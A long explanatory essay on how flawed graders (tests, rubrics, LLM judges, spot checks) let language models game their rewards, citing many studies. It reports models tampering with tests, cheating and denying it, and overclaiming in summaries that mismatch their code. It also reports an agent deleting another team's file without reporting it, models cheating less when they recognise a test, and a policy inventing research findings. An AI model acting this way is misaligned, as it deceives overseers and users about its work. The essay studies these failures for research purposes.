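Automatic test writing adds its own errors. When Rajan used a language model to write tests to reject incorrect patches, 65 of 105 failed on the correct solution. One test required an HTML-encoding function to decode symbols instead, and an LLM judge had approved it. Running every new test on a known correct solution catches such mistakes with little effort.

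### What maintainers turn down

A patch that behaves correctly may still be unwelcome if it is hard to maintain. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems and decide whether they would merge each one, meaning add it to the project. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

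The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even with that adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and these are false positives in the usual sense. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests could not detect. The share of patches that passed the tests rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but the share that maintainers also accepted barely changed. Most of the additional passing patches were rejected only for code quality. METR didn't test whether training on test results caused this, but rewarding code for its behaviour and ignoring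 its quality would be expected to produce this pattern.

The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and each had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after getting comments. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

Newer benchmarks are designed to score what maintainers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) centers on whether a maintainer would merge the change. Its successor, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), grades each patch against criteria from open-source maintainers and gives zero to any patch that fails an essential one. When FrontierCode 2.0 launched in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. The same three models had scored between 47.6% and 54.6% on the previous version. The new version has larger tasks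 as well as stricter criteria, so the lower scores don't come from the criteria alone. The scores are also weighted totals, so 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches.

A list of criteria covers design and thoroughness better than tests do, but it is still a partial grader. If developers train a model on it, the model gets no reward for anything the maintainers forgot to write down.

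### Less visible cheating

The bugs in Zhang's study came from programs that looked like honest attempts. Other models take shortcuts that no reasonable user would accept, including tampering with the tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found exploits in 0% to 13.9% of runs by 13 older models.

Such behaviour was still common among leading models in mid-2026. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that all five frontier models it had tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Most would not admit it when asked.

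By December, some models were cheating much less in tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the security company Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The scenarios go beyond writing code. In one, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

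Low rates of reward hacking in tests are less reassuring if models recognise the tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) ran a task with an obvious planted shortcut, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time without the sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being in a test had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

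### From the code to the summary

The same tests of Fable 5.2 suggest that errors could also go unnoticed when a model's explanation doesn't match its code. On most of the tasks in peralice's unfinished benchmark, the model almost never cheated, but an automatic grader marked a few runs as cheating. After skimming them, peralice at first suspected the grader was wrong, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in some explanations differed from those in the code by enough to change what the solution did.

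On a separate programming task with known weaknesses in its scoring, Fable 5.2 did much of the work outside the part of the program that the scorer measured. Overall, it seemed to overclaim and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. These findings come from a couple of days' work by one person, who calls the work very tentative and later softened the post's title. Still, the post describes a careful reader trusting a model's account over a grader that was right.

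Reviewers have good reason to rely on summaries, since reading every line takes time that AI-written code was supposed to save. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of bugs when reading the code and 10% when reading only the summary. If the reviewer reads the code for 80% of patches, half of the buggy ones get through, a false-positive rate of 50%. If the number of patches grows and the reviewer reads the code for only 30% of them, the rate rises to 75%, even though the model writes the same code as before.

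How training affects the summary depends on what the grader scores. If only the tests count, GRPO gives the summary the same advantage as the code. A misleading summary of a passing program is then reinforced as much as an honest one, and nothing corrects it. If the reward comes from a reviewer who reads mainly the summary, a misleading one can get a higher reward. For the pack function, a reviewer would probably approve "Works for all quantities" more often than "I haven't checked exact multiples". The same incentive led Lang and colleagues' simulated assistant to hide its error messages.

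None of these studies trained a model on reviewers' approval and then counted false statements in its summaries. The claim that the problem is moving from code to summaries therefore rests on that incentive and a few observed cases. Summaries are easier to check than prose in Tigrinya because a reviewer can often turn their claims into tests. If a summary states that the pack function works for all quantities, the reviewer can run it with 28 tablets and a pack size of 28 and see it return 2 instead of 1.

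## Grading medical, scientific and other specialist writing

A reviewer who doubts a claim about code can often run the code. A claim about medicine takes knowledge to check, even when it is in plain English. Suppose the pharmacy also wants the model to answer customers' questions, such as "Can I take ibuprofen with ramipril?" (Ramipril is a common drug for high blood pressure.) A shop assistant who has never studied pharmacology grades this answer:

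"Yes. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug and ramipril is an ACE inhibitor. They act on separate systems, so they do not affect each other (Harlow, 2019). Ask your doctor if you have any concerns."

The assistant sees the right drug classes, a reason, a reference and sensible advice. In a few minutes, the assistant could find out whether Harlow's paper exists, but probably not whether it supports the claim. The assistant could also check whether the answer covers the expected topics, such as side effects and alternatives. But the assistant would need a pharmacist's knowledge to see that the reason is false. Both drugs affect blood flow in the kidneys and can damage the kidneys when taken together, and ibuprofen can also make ramipril less effective at lowering blood pressure.

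### Irrelevant science in explanations

Psychologists have measured how much irrelevant scientific detail sways non-experts. In 2008, a team led by Deena Weisberg showed people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones restated the finding. Some explanations also included a sentence about the brain that added nothing to the logic. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, and the added sentence attributed this to circuits in the frontal lobe.

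Irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students on a neuroscience course, but not to 48 experts, according to the summary in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). The paper also cites a later meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople.

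A preregistered study of 430 people by Väth and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of explanations mostly among people with less expertise. But the effect doesn't appear with every explanation. Väth and colleagues also had 887 students each rate one explanation of a finding about known facts, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding an irrelevant neuroscience sentence lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one.

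The added neuroscience also made explanations longer and more technical, so *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested these features separately. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than bad ones. Irrelevant neuroscience and extra length independently added 0.23 and 0.22 points. In another experiment, people chose the more satisfying of two explanations or called them equal. They chose the good one 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned the brain, and 51.7% when only the bad one did.

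Technical vocabulary made no detectable difference to how satisfying readers found the explanations. Explanations that mentioned "brain scans" and a "visual area" were as satisfying as ones that mentioned "fMRI scans" and the "parietal lobe". The subject matter seems to have impressed readers more than the terminology. Weisberg and colleagues note that an earlier claim that pictures of brains have a similar effect has mostly failed to replicate.

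A reward model trained on such ratings would still score good explanations higher on average, but it would also add a little reward for irrelevant science. If none of the answers in a GRPO group gives the real mechanism, that small addition may determine which answers the algorithm reinforces.

### Grading with a rubric

To avoid relying on general impressions, developers often grade specialist answers with a rubric, a list of criteria written for one question. A language model called a verifier decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is:

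(weight of desired features present + weight of undesired features absent) / total weight

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. They trained it separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B.

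A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results with the same rubrics but was not used in training. Before training, the weak verifier matched the panel's majority verdict 82.9% of the time in medicine and 75.8% in science. The strong verifier matched it 92.1% of the time in both.

The panel is only a stand-in for a gold label. On a separate set of expert-marked answers, the panel's members agreed with the experts about as well as experts typically agree with one another. But the strong verifier did just as well on that test, so its closer agreement with the panel could partly come from errors they share.

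### The exploitation rate

When a verifier starts to credit a criterion that it previously marked as unmet, either the policy has improved or the verifier has made a mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's answers every 25 training steps and calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the verifier newly credits 20 criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects eight of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit doesn't count toward the numerator if even one judge accepts it.

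| Subject | Weak verifier, start to end of training | Strong verifier, throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

The rate showed no upward trend with the strong verifier. With the weak verifier, it rose by about the same amount in medicine when the researchers repeated the training with 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter policies.

The rate can rise because the policy is gaining fewer deserved credits, even if it gains no more undeserved ones at each step. If it gains 61 deserved credits and 39 undeserved ones early in training, then 21 and 39 later, the rate goes from 39% to 65%. The panel's scores are therefore useful too. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy did learn something from the weak verifier, but the training reward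 kept rising after the learning had stopped.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, showed the same pattern. With the weak verifier, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

### How verifiers gave undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 undeserved credits by the kind of mistake the verifier made. Three kinds were about equally common. The examples below are invented and all concern the question about ibuprofen and ramipril.

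| Mistake | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Advises against regular ibuprofen and explains the risk to the kidneys | "Avoid taking ibuprofen regularly." |
| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | States that paracetamol is usually a better choice | "Ask about other painkillers." |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | States that ibuprofen can weaken ramipril's effect | "Ibuprofen interacts with many medicines." |

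The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Those proportions barely changed during training. Training seems to have amplified existing errors rather than led to new tricks.

The shop assistant could catch all three mistakes in the table without knowing any medicine, by reading the criterion and the answer closely. A rubric written by experts lets a careful non-expert check whether particular facts are present. It is much less help in spotting false statements that the experts didn't anticipate.

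### A signal for when to stop

The exploitation rate takes three expensive models to calculate. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable those answers are under the policy with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

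gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

A token is a word or part of a word. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when given the rubric.

Those answers are a good target because a model given the criteria can usually follow them. Before training, the panel gave the policy's medical answers a score of 0.75 when the rubric was in the prompt and 0.25 when it wasn't. In the run with the weak verifier, the ordinary answers never scored above 0.38.

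Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak verifiers, the gap closed until midway through training, then stalled or widened. In every run, it reached its best point within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap stops closing.

Stopping at the right time had a modest benefit. Across three policy sizes in the medical setting with the weak verifier, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak. Because the gap measures progress towards the rubric's criteria, it also can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

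### A careful verifier with an incomplete rubric

The strong verifier made fewer mistakes, but the panel preferred the model trained with it to the original only when judging with the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel pairs of medical answers, one from each model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but they preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The judges' average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show why.

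| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

When the researchers classified nearly 13,000 of the rubrics' criteria, they found that 90.2% of the weight was for including content that should be present, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other undesirable content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list every way it could go wrong.

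Suppose the pharmacy's rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, nine for topics to mention and one for containing no false statements. Even with a verifier that judges every criterion correctly, a short, accurate answer that covers four topics scores 5 out of 10, while a long answer that covers eight topics and includes a dangerous mistake scores 8.

The trained model's answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for content to include, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for content to avoid. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Arunkumar and colleagues' policy similarly padded its explanations when its grader ignored irrelevant citations.

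The extra errors seem to come mainly from the extra claims. When the researchers compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, answers that met more of the criteria for what to include also tended to contain more incorrect claims. The share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met. But even at a constant error rate, a patient reads more errors in an answer that makes more claims. If 5% of claims are wrong, an answer with 10 claims contains 0.5 errors on average, and one with 30 contains 1.5.

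Judging without the rubric also favors certain kinds of answers. Judges were told to rate conciseness and relevance, among other qualities, and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several mistakes. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from judging the answers by different criteria. A doctor who wanted a full list of possible diagnoses might agree with the rubric's scores. No doctors or scientists compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, so it isn't clear how much worse an expert would find them.

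HealthBench is itself a rubric, so the result also affects how to read its scores. The policy trained with the strong verifier improved on HealthBench from about 0.21 to 0.31, but judges without a rubric lowered their overall rating of its HealthBench answers from 4.64 to 4.41. That drop is much smaller than the one on questions like those used in training. HealthBench's greater weight on avoiding bad content (22.5%) can't alone explain the smaller drop, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's criteria.

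A stronger verifier still reduced the decline. When GPT-5.4 judged the outputs without the rubric, its overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Each setting had only one training run. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent the decline, so the link to the rubrics' one-sided weights is plausible but unproven.

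### Reviewers who notice a problem and accept the paper

A rubric can miss an error because nobody listed it. A grader can also notice an error and give a high score anyway. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BadScientist*. They had GPT-5 write papers about AI research with invented results, then had o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 review them.

The researchers set the acceptance threshold using 200 real submissions to the 2025 ICLR conference, so that the reviewers would accept papers at about the conference's rate of 32%. At that threshold, the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 had presented the results. Papers that claimed unusually large improvements were accepted most often. With a slightly lower threshold, the reviewers accepted 82% of those papers.

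At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern about 31% to 52% of the fabricated papers. o3 raised concerns most often, but it still gave acceptable scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged. Similarly, Gozel's code judge correctly described a bug but awarded full marks.

In training, a reviewer's written doubts would have no effect on the policy unless they lowered the score. Jiang and colleagues recommend not accepting a paper with an integrity warning unless a senior reviewer overrides it. A developer could similarly cap the reward for any output the judge flags, though false alarms would then penalise honest work.

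False alarms were common in this experiment. The researchers asked the reviewers to look for fabrication in 50 real and 50 invented papers. When o3 did only this check, it flagged 98% of the invented papers and 84% of the real ones. It was most accurate, at 67%, when it also wrote a normal review; guessing would give 50%. The other two models' accuracy stayed between 45% and 56%. Adding the fabrication check to the review also raised the overall acceptance rate from 28% to 44%, although some of the extra papers accepted may have been real ones that deserved it.

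The reviewers could read only the paper. A skilled human reviewer might struggle too, since skillfully fabricated data can look the same as real data. GPT-5 also wrote without feedback from the reviewers, so the acceptance rates don't show what a policy could learn if it were trained against those reviewers.

### Grant abstracts that look real

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a policy, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, to produce convincing specialist text. They gave it only the titles of grants from the US National Institutes of Health and had it write the abstracts. A larger Qwen model, the judge, learned to distinguish real abstracts from generated ones. The policy's reward was the probability that the judge assigned to its abstract being real. Both models kept training, so the judge could learn to recognise new patterns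 in the policy's abstracts.

The researchers tested the result by showing evaluators a title with one real and one generated abstract and asking which was generated. The fooling rate is how often the evaluators chose wrongly, so 50% means they couldn't tell the two apart. The human evaluators had or were studying for a PhD in a biomedical field.

| Writer of the generated abstract | Human experts fooled | Five LLM judges fooled, average |
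|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Qwen model before training | 44% | 4% or less |
| Qwen model after training | 55% | 35% |

Training clearly made the abstracts more convincing to LLM judges. The evidence that it did the same for people is weaker, because the trained model's 55% has a margin of error of nine points and the untrained model already scored 44%. The LLM judges remained better than the experts at spotting generated text, perhaps because they detected subtle differences in style.

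The judge had to identify which abstract was generated, and a generated abstract could still describe good science. But the setup encouraged the model to invent findings. In one abstract about kidney injury, the trained model reported that its treatment had outperformed a leading drug candidate in preliminary studies in mice. There were no such studies, because the model had received only a title. Real abstracts often cite preliminary findings, so imitating them meant making some up. The researchers plan to give real results to both the model being trained and the judge.

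The same method taught the policy to be correct when the task had one right answer. Bou and colleagues trained a small model to multiply four-digit numbers, again using a judge that learned to distinguish reference answers from generated ones. The model reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% when an exact check supplied the reward. Every reference answer was the correct product, so the policy could match them only by multiplying correctly. This is not true of grant abstracts, because a generated one can match the real ones in every visible respect and still be untrue.

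A judge that doesn't keep learning can fail more obviously. In a related experiment, the policy wrote research abstracts on any topic, and Claude Haiku 4.5, with fixed weights, compared each one with a real biomedical abstract. Haiku was told that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 outputs were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, an ecotoxicology topic.

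Each oyster abstract looked like a real study, with sample sizes, species names and statistical tests. A grader would notice the repetition only by reading several together. With a judge that kept learning, the policy avoided this collapse and moved to varied biomedical topics. That judge also used a different model and scoring method, so continued learning may not explain the whole difference.

### Separating jargon from completeness and genre

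None of these training experiments isolates the effect of jargon. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics rewarded completeness, and one of their sample criteria was jargon-free language. Bou and colleagues' policy learned a whole genre of writing, including hypotheses, aims and preliminary findings as well as technical terms. Weisberg and colleagues varied only the terminology, but they studied people's ratings and did not train a model.

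The distinction affects what a developer should look for, because a program that counts technical terms would miss an answer padded with plain-language disclaimers, or one that claims "brain scans show" something irrelevant. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred explanations that were longer, included more causes, or gave the phenomenon an empty label, and only the empty label is close to jargon.

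The pharmacy could separate the effects before training by preparing four versions of the false answer about ibuprofen:

- The false claim in plain words.
- The same claim with technical terms in place of everyday ones.
- The plain version with several true paragraphs on related topics.
- The plain version in the layout of an official patient leaflet.

It would do this for perhaps a hundred false answers, show each assistant only one version of any answer, and compare the four FPRs. It would also include correct answers, as in the test of reassuring sentences on labels.

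To find out whether training increases jargon, the pharmacy would need to train one policy on the assistants' verdicts and another on a pharmacist's. Technical terms might become more common in both, since precise answers sometimes need them. If they became more common only in the policy trained on the assistants' verdicts, and its answers were no more accurate, that would be evidence that it had learned to use jargon because it won the assistants' approval.

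## Grading long documents

A grader who understands every sentence in a long report can still misjudge it, because checking every claim takes too long. Suppose the pharmacy's owner asks the model for a 60-page review of dispensing errors, in plain English, with 100 factual claims and a source for each. Looking up one claim takes about five minutes, so checking them all would take more than eight hours. An owner who has only an hour will probably read the introduction and summary, skim the headings, and look up a few claims.

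### Ten claims out of a hundred

Suppose five of the 100 claims are false. The owner looks up ten at random and rejects the review if any of them is false. The chance that all ten are true is:

(95/100) × (94/99) × … × (86/91) ≈ 0.58

The review therefore passes 58% of the time. The owner would have to look up 45 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five false ones. Both figures assume that the owner recognises every false claim they look up. An owner who recognises only 60% of them would pass the review 73% of the time instead of 58%.

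Spot checks work better as a training reward than as a final inspection. A review with no false claims always passes, so accuracy earns more reward on average, and the policy can't predict which claims the owner will check. The checks miss false claims at random, and random grading errors mostly slowed learning in Egashira and colleagues' experiments with sums.

A policy can still weaken a spot check by padding. If it adds 100 true but trivial claims and keeps the five false ones, the document passes a check of ten claims 77% of the time. Checking a fixed share of the claims prevents this. Checking 20 of the 200 claims brings the pass rate back to 59%.

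If the grader reads only the introduction and summary, the policy can learn to be careful only in those parts, because a false claim on page 40 doesn't lower its reward. According to *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), unsupported statements tend to cluster near the end of long outputs, where a hurried reader is least likely to look.

### Text the grader never reaches

An LLM judge can miss the end of a document because every model has a limit on how many tokens it can read at once, and some grading programs drop whatever doesn't fit. If a judge receives only the first 8,000 tokens of a 12,000-token review, it can't catch an error in the last third unless the first two-thirds reveal it. GRPO then gives the unread third the same advantage as the rest. A program may also truncate the source material, as the code for the QuALITY experiment did.

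An outright rejection is easier to notice. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested small, fast judging models on questions about long texts. One model's server rejected 72 of 243 items as too long. Two others could read only 32,000 tokens and scored 0% on the 64,000-token items, although they were right on 70% and 74% of the items they did answer. If a developer gave rejected reports a score of zero during training, the policy would learn to write shorter ones.

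Judges also make more mistakes on long texts that do fit. *LongRM* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers about a document. With less than 1,000 tokens of text, most did well and one was nearly perfect. At 4,000 tokens, every model fell below 50%, no better than guessing. Leading models have since improved a great deal. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% as the text grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Kev-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, did about as well as the larger judges at 4,000 tokens but lost about 20 points at 8,000, so a developer who tested it only on short texts would not have seen the drop.

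Accuracy also depends on where the evidence appears in the text. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested three models on texts of up to 16,000 tokens and found that all three were least accurate when the relevant sentence was near the middle.

### Book summaries

Researchers met these problems early in work on summarising novels, where even a conscientious grader can't read the whole book for every output. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise books in stages. The model summarised short sections, then combined and summarised those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. At each stage, people compared two outputs against the model's input, which was either a section of the book or a set of earlier summaries. Wu and colleagues estimated that each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much without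 the stages, because someone would have had to read the book.

A grader at one stage can't see mistakes made at the stage below. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter shows that this means a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A later summary that repeated this mistake would be faithful to its input and deserve full marks. If each stage kept 95% of claims accurate, about 86% would be accurate after three stages.

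Wu and colleagues tested the final summaries by paying two people to read each of 40 new books. The readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better. They rated whole-book summaries well below the summaries from any single stage, as we would expect if errors accumulate. The best model's summaries received a 6 out of 7 just over 5% of the time.

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) reduced the cost by hiring people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. Fourteen readers checked 3,158 claims from 130 summaries of 26 books, for $5,200. They marked 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful to the book, and between 69% and 78% of the other models' claims. About half of the unfaithful claims took indirect reasoning to refute, because no single sentence in the book contradicted them.

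Kim and colleagues then had language models do the same checking on seven of the books. The best method gave Claude 3 Opus the entire book and one claim at a time. Its F1 score for spotting unfaithful claims, which combines the share of unfaithful claims it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, was 58 out of 100. Plain accuracy would have hidden this weakness, because only 69 of the 723 claims were unfaithful and a judge that accepted everything would have been right 90% of the time. The models are old now, but accuracy would still be misleading for a newer judge tested on mostly correct text.

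The judge did worse when given only the passages that human readers had quoted as evidence than when given the whole book. A short quotation often made sense only to someone who knew the story.

### Judging research reports

AI research agents search the web and write reports with citations that often run to thousands of words. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) compares LLM judges with human experts on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. The table shows how often a judge's preference between two documents matched the experts', first with no guidance and then with a rubric. A tie is also a possible answer, so guessing can score below 50%.

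| Judge | Published set of research reports | New set of research reports | Insight in clinical reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 55% → 71% | 43% → 50% | 54% → 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% → 71% | 36% → 44% | 41% → 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% → 72% | 44% → 57% | 46% → 39% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60% → 71% | 51% → 56% | 51% → 48% |

Rubrics helped the judges with both sets of research reports but made them slightly worse at grading the clinical reviews, where they had to assess how much insight a review offered. Even with a rubric, the judges disagreed with the experts on about half of the pairs in the new set, which Chen and colleagues built to preserve the tables, figures and layout of real reports.

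Judges can also be more accurate when they compare reports than when they score each one separately. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), judges that saw two reports together picked the better one about 25 percentage points more often than judges that scored each report separately. The reports were on the same question, and their lengths differed by no more than 10%. The separate scores clustered on a few values, usually 80 and 85, so many reports tied. When all the reports in a group tie, GRPO has no training signal.

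The reference verdicts in this benchmark came from other LLM judges with detailed rubrics, and people removed only those they completely disagreed with. The accuracy figures therefore partly measure agreement between models. Liu and colleagues also read 52 cases where judges went wrong. In 33, the judge assessed something other than what the rubric specified. In four, it missed absent or invented references, often because precise-looking numbers misled it.

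### Working links and unsupported claims

A hurried reader can easily check that a citation's link opens and that the page is about the right subject. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether those checks are enough. They had 14 models write reports on research questions, then checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim.

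For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. For GPT-5.4, 94% of citations were relevant and 48% supported the claim. A grader who checked only the topic would therefore have accepted at least 88% of the citations that did not support the claim.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of searches and other tool calls a model could make while researching from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links were still just as good, so a longer list of sources would have made the work look better.

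These figures depend on strict rules, under which a claim failed if the judge was uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. Other tests give different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark where citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another where the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. A claim can also be true even if its citation doesn't support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims were supported by a different source cited elsewhere in the same answer.

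A single percentage is also easy to game. An agent can get perfect citation accuracy by citing a source for one safe fact and leaving everything else uncited. *DeepTRACE* (2025) therefore adds citation thoroughness, the share of all possible correct links between statements and sources that the answer includes. In its worked example, four of seven citations are accurate, but the sources could have supported ten accurate citations, so accuracy is 57% and thoroughness is 40%.

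Some groups of readers seem to reward unsupported citations more than others. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that on the website of the same name, where people compare answers from AI search tools, irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances of being preferred almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. *SciArena* (2025) reports that users of a similar site for questions about scientific literature preferred correctly attributed citations. LLM judges also differ. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), one reward model was 13 points less likely to choose the answer with more citations, while two other judges showed no significant preference. Developers therefore have to test whether a grader favors citations.

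### The preference for length

Length is the surface feature with the longest record of evidence. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to the link between length and reward in RLHF. Reward models tended to score longer answers higher, and policies trained against them became wordier.

Evaluators often correct for this with length-controlled scoring. They fit a formula in which the odds of one answer beating another depend on the systems that wrote them and on the difference in length:

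log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (how much longer A is)

Comparing the systems' strengths alone estimates which would win if their answers were equally long. *SciArena* reports a length effect, γ, of 0.14 for its own users, 0.25 for the general site Chatbot Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena. If two systems were equally strong, the one whose answer was one unit longer would win about 54% of votes on SciArena and 58% on Search Arena.

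The correction changes how finished models are ranked, but not the reward used to train them. It can also go too far, since some answers are longer because they cover more.

Removing the preference for length from reward models has proved difficult. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.53 between length and score in a standard reward model. Its correction lowered this to 0.47, the best result among the methods it compared. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 in newer reward models, and in one model the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after a correction.

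A length penalty can make a model's answers less accurate as well as shorter. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. With a penalty, the model wrote less, sounded more confident and answered fewer factual questions correctly. Without one, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that the penalty discourages caveats, which add length. At 4 points per 100 tokens, a ten-token warning that a figure is uncertain lowers the reward by 0.4 points.

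Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published reward corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without shifting the policy towards another. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a policy or select outputs, then measuring the outputs' confidence and flattery as well as their length.

### What training does to long reports

No published study that trains research agents with reinforcement learning appears to have measured whether the agents add citations, headings or claims that nobody checks. The closest evidence comes from studies of shorter answers and of models that other developers had already trained.

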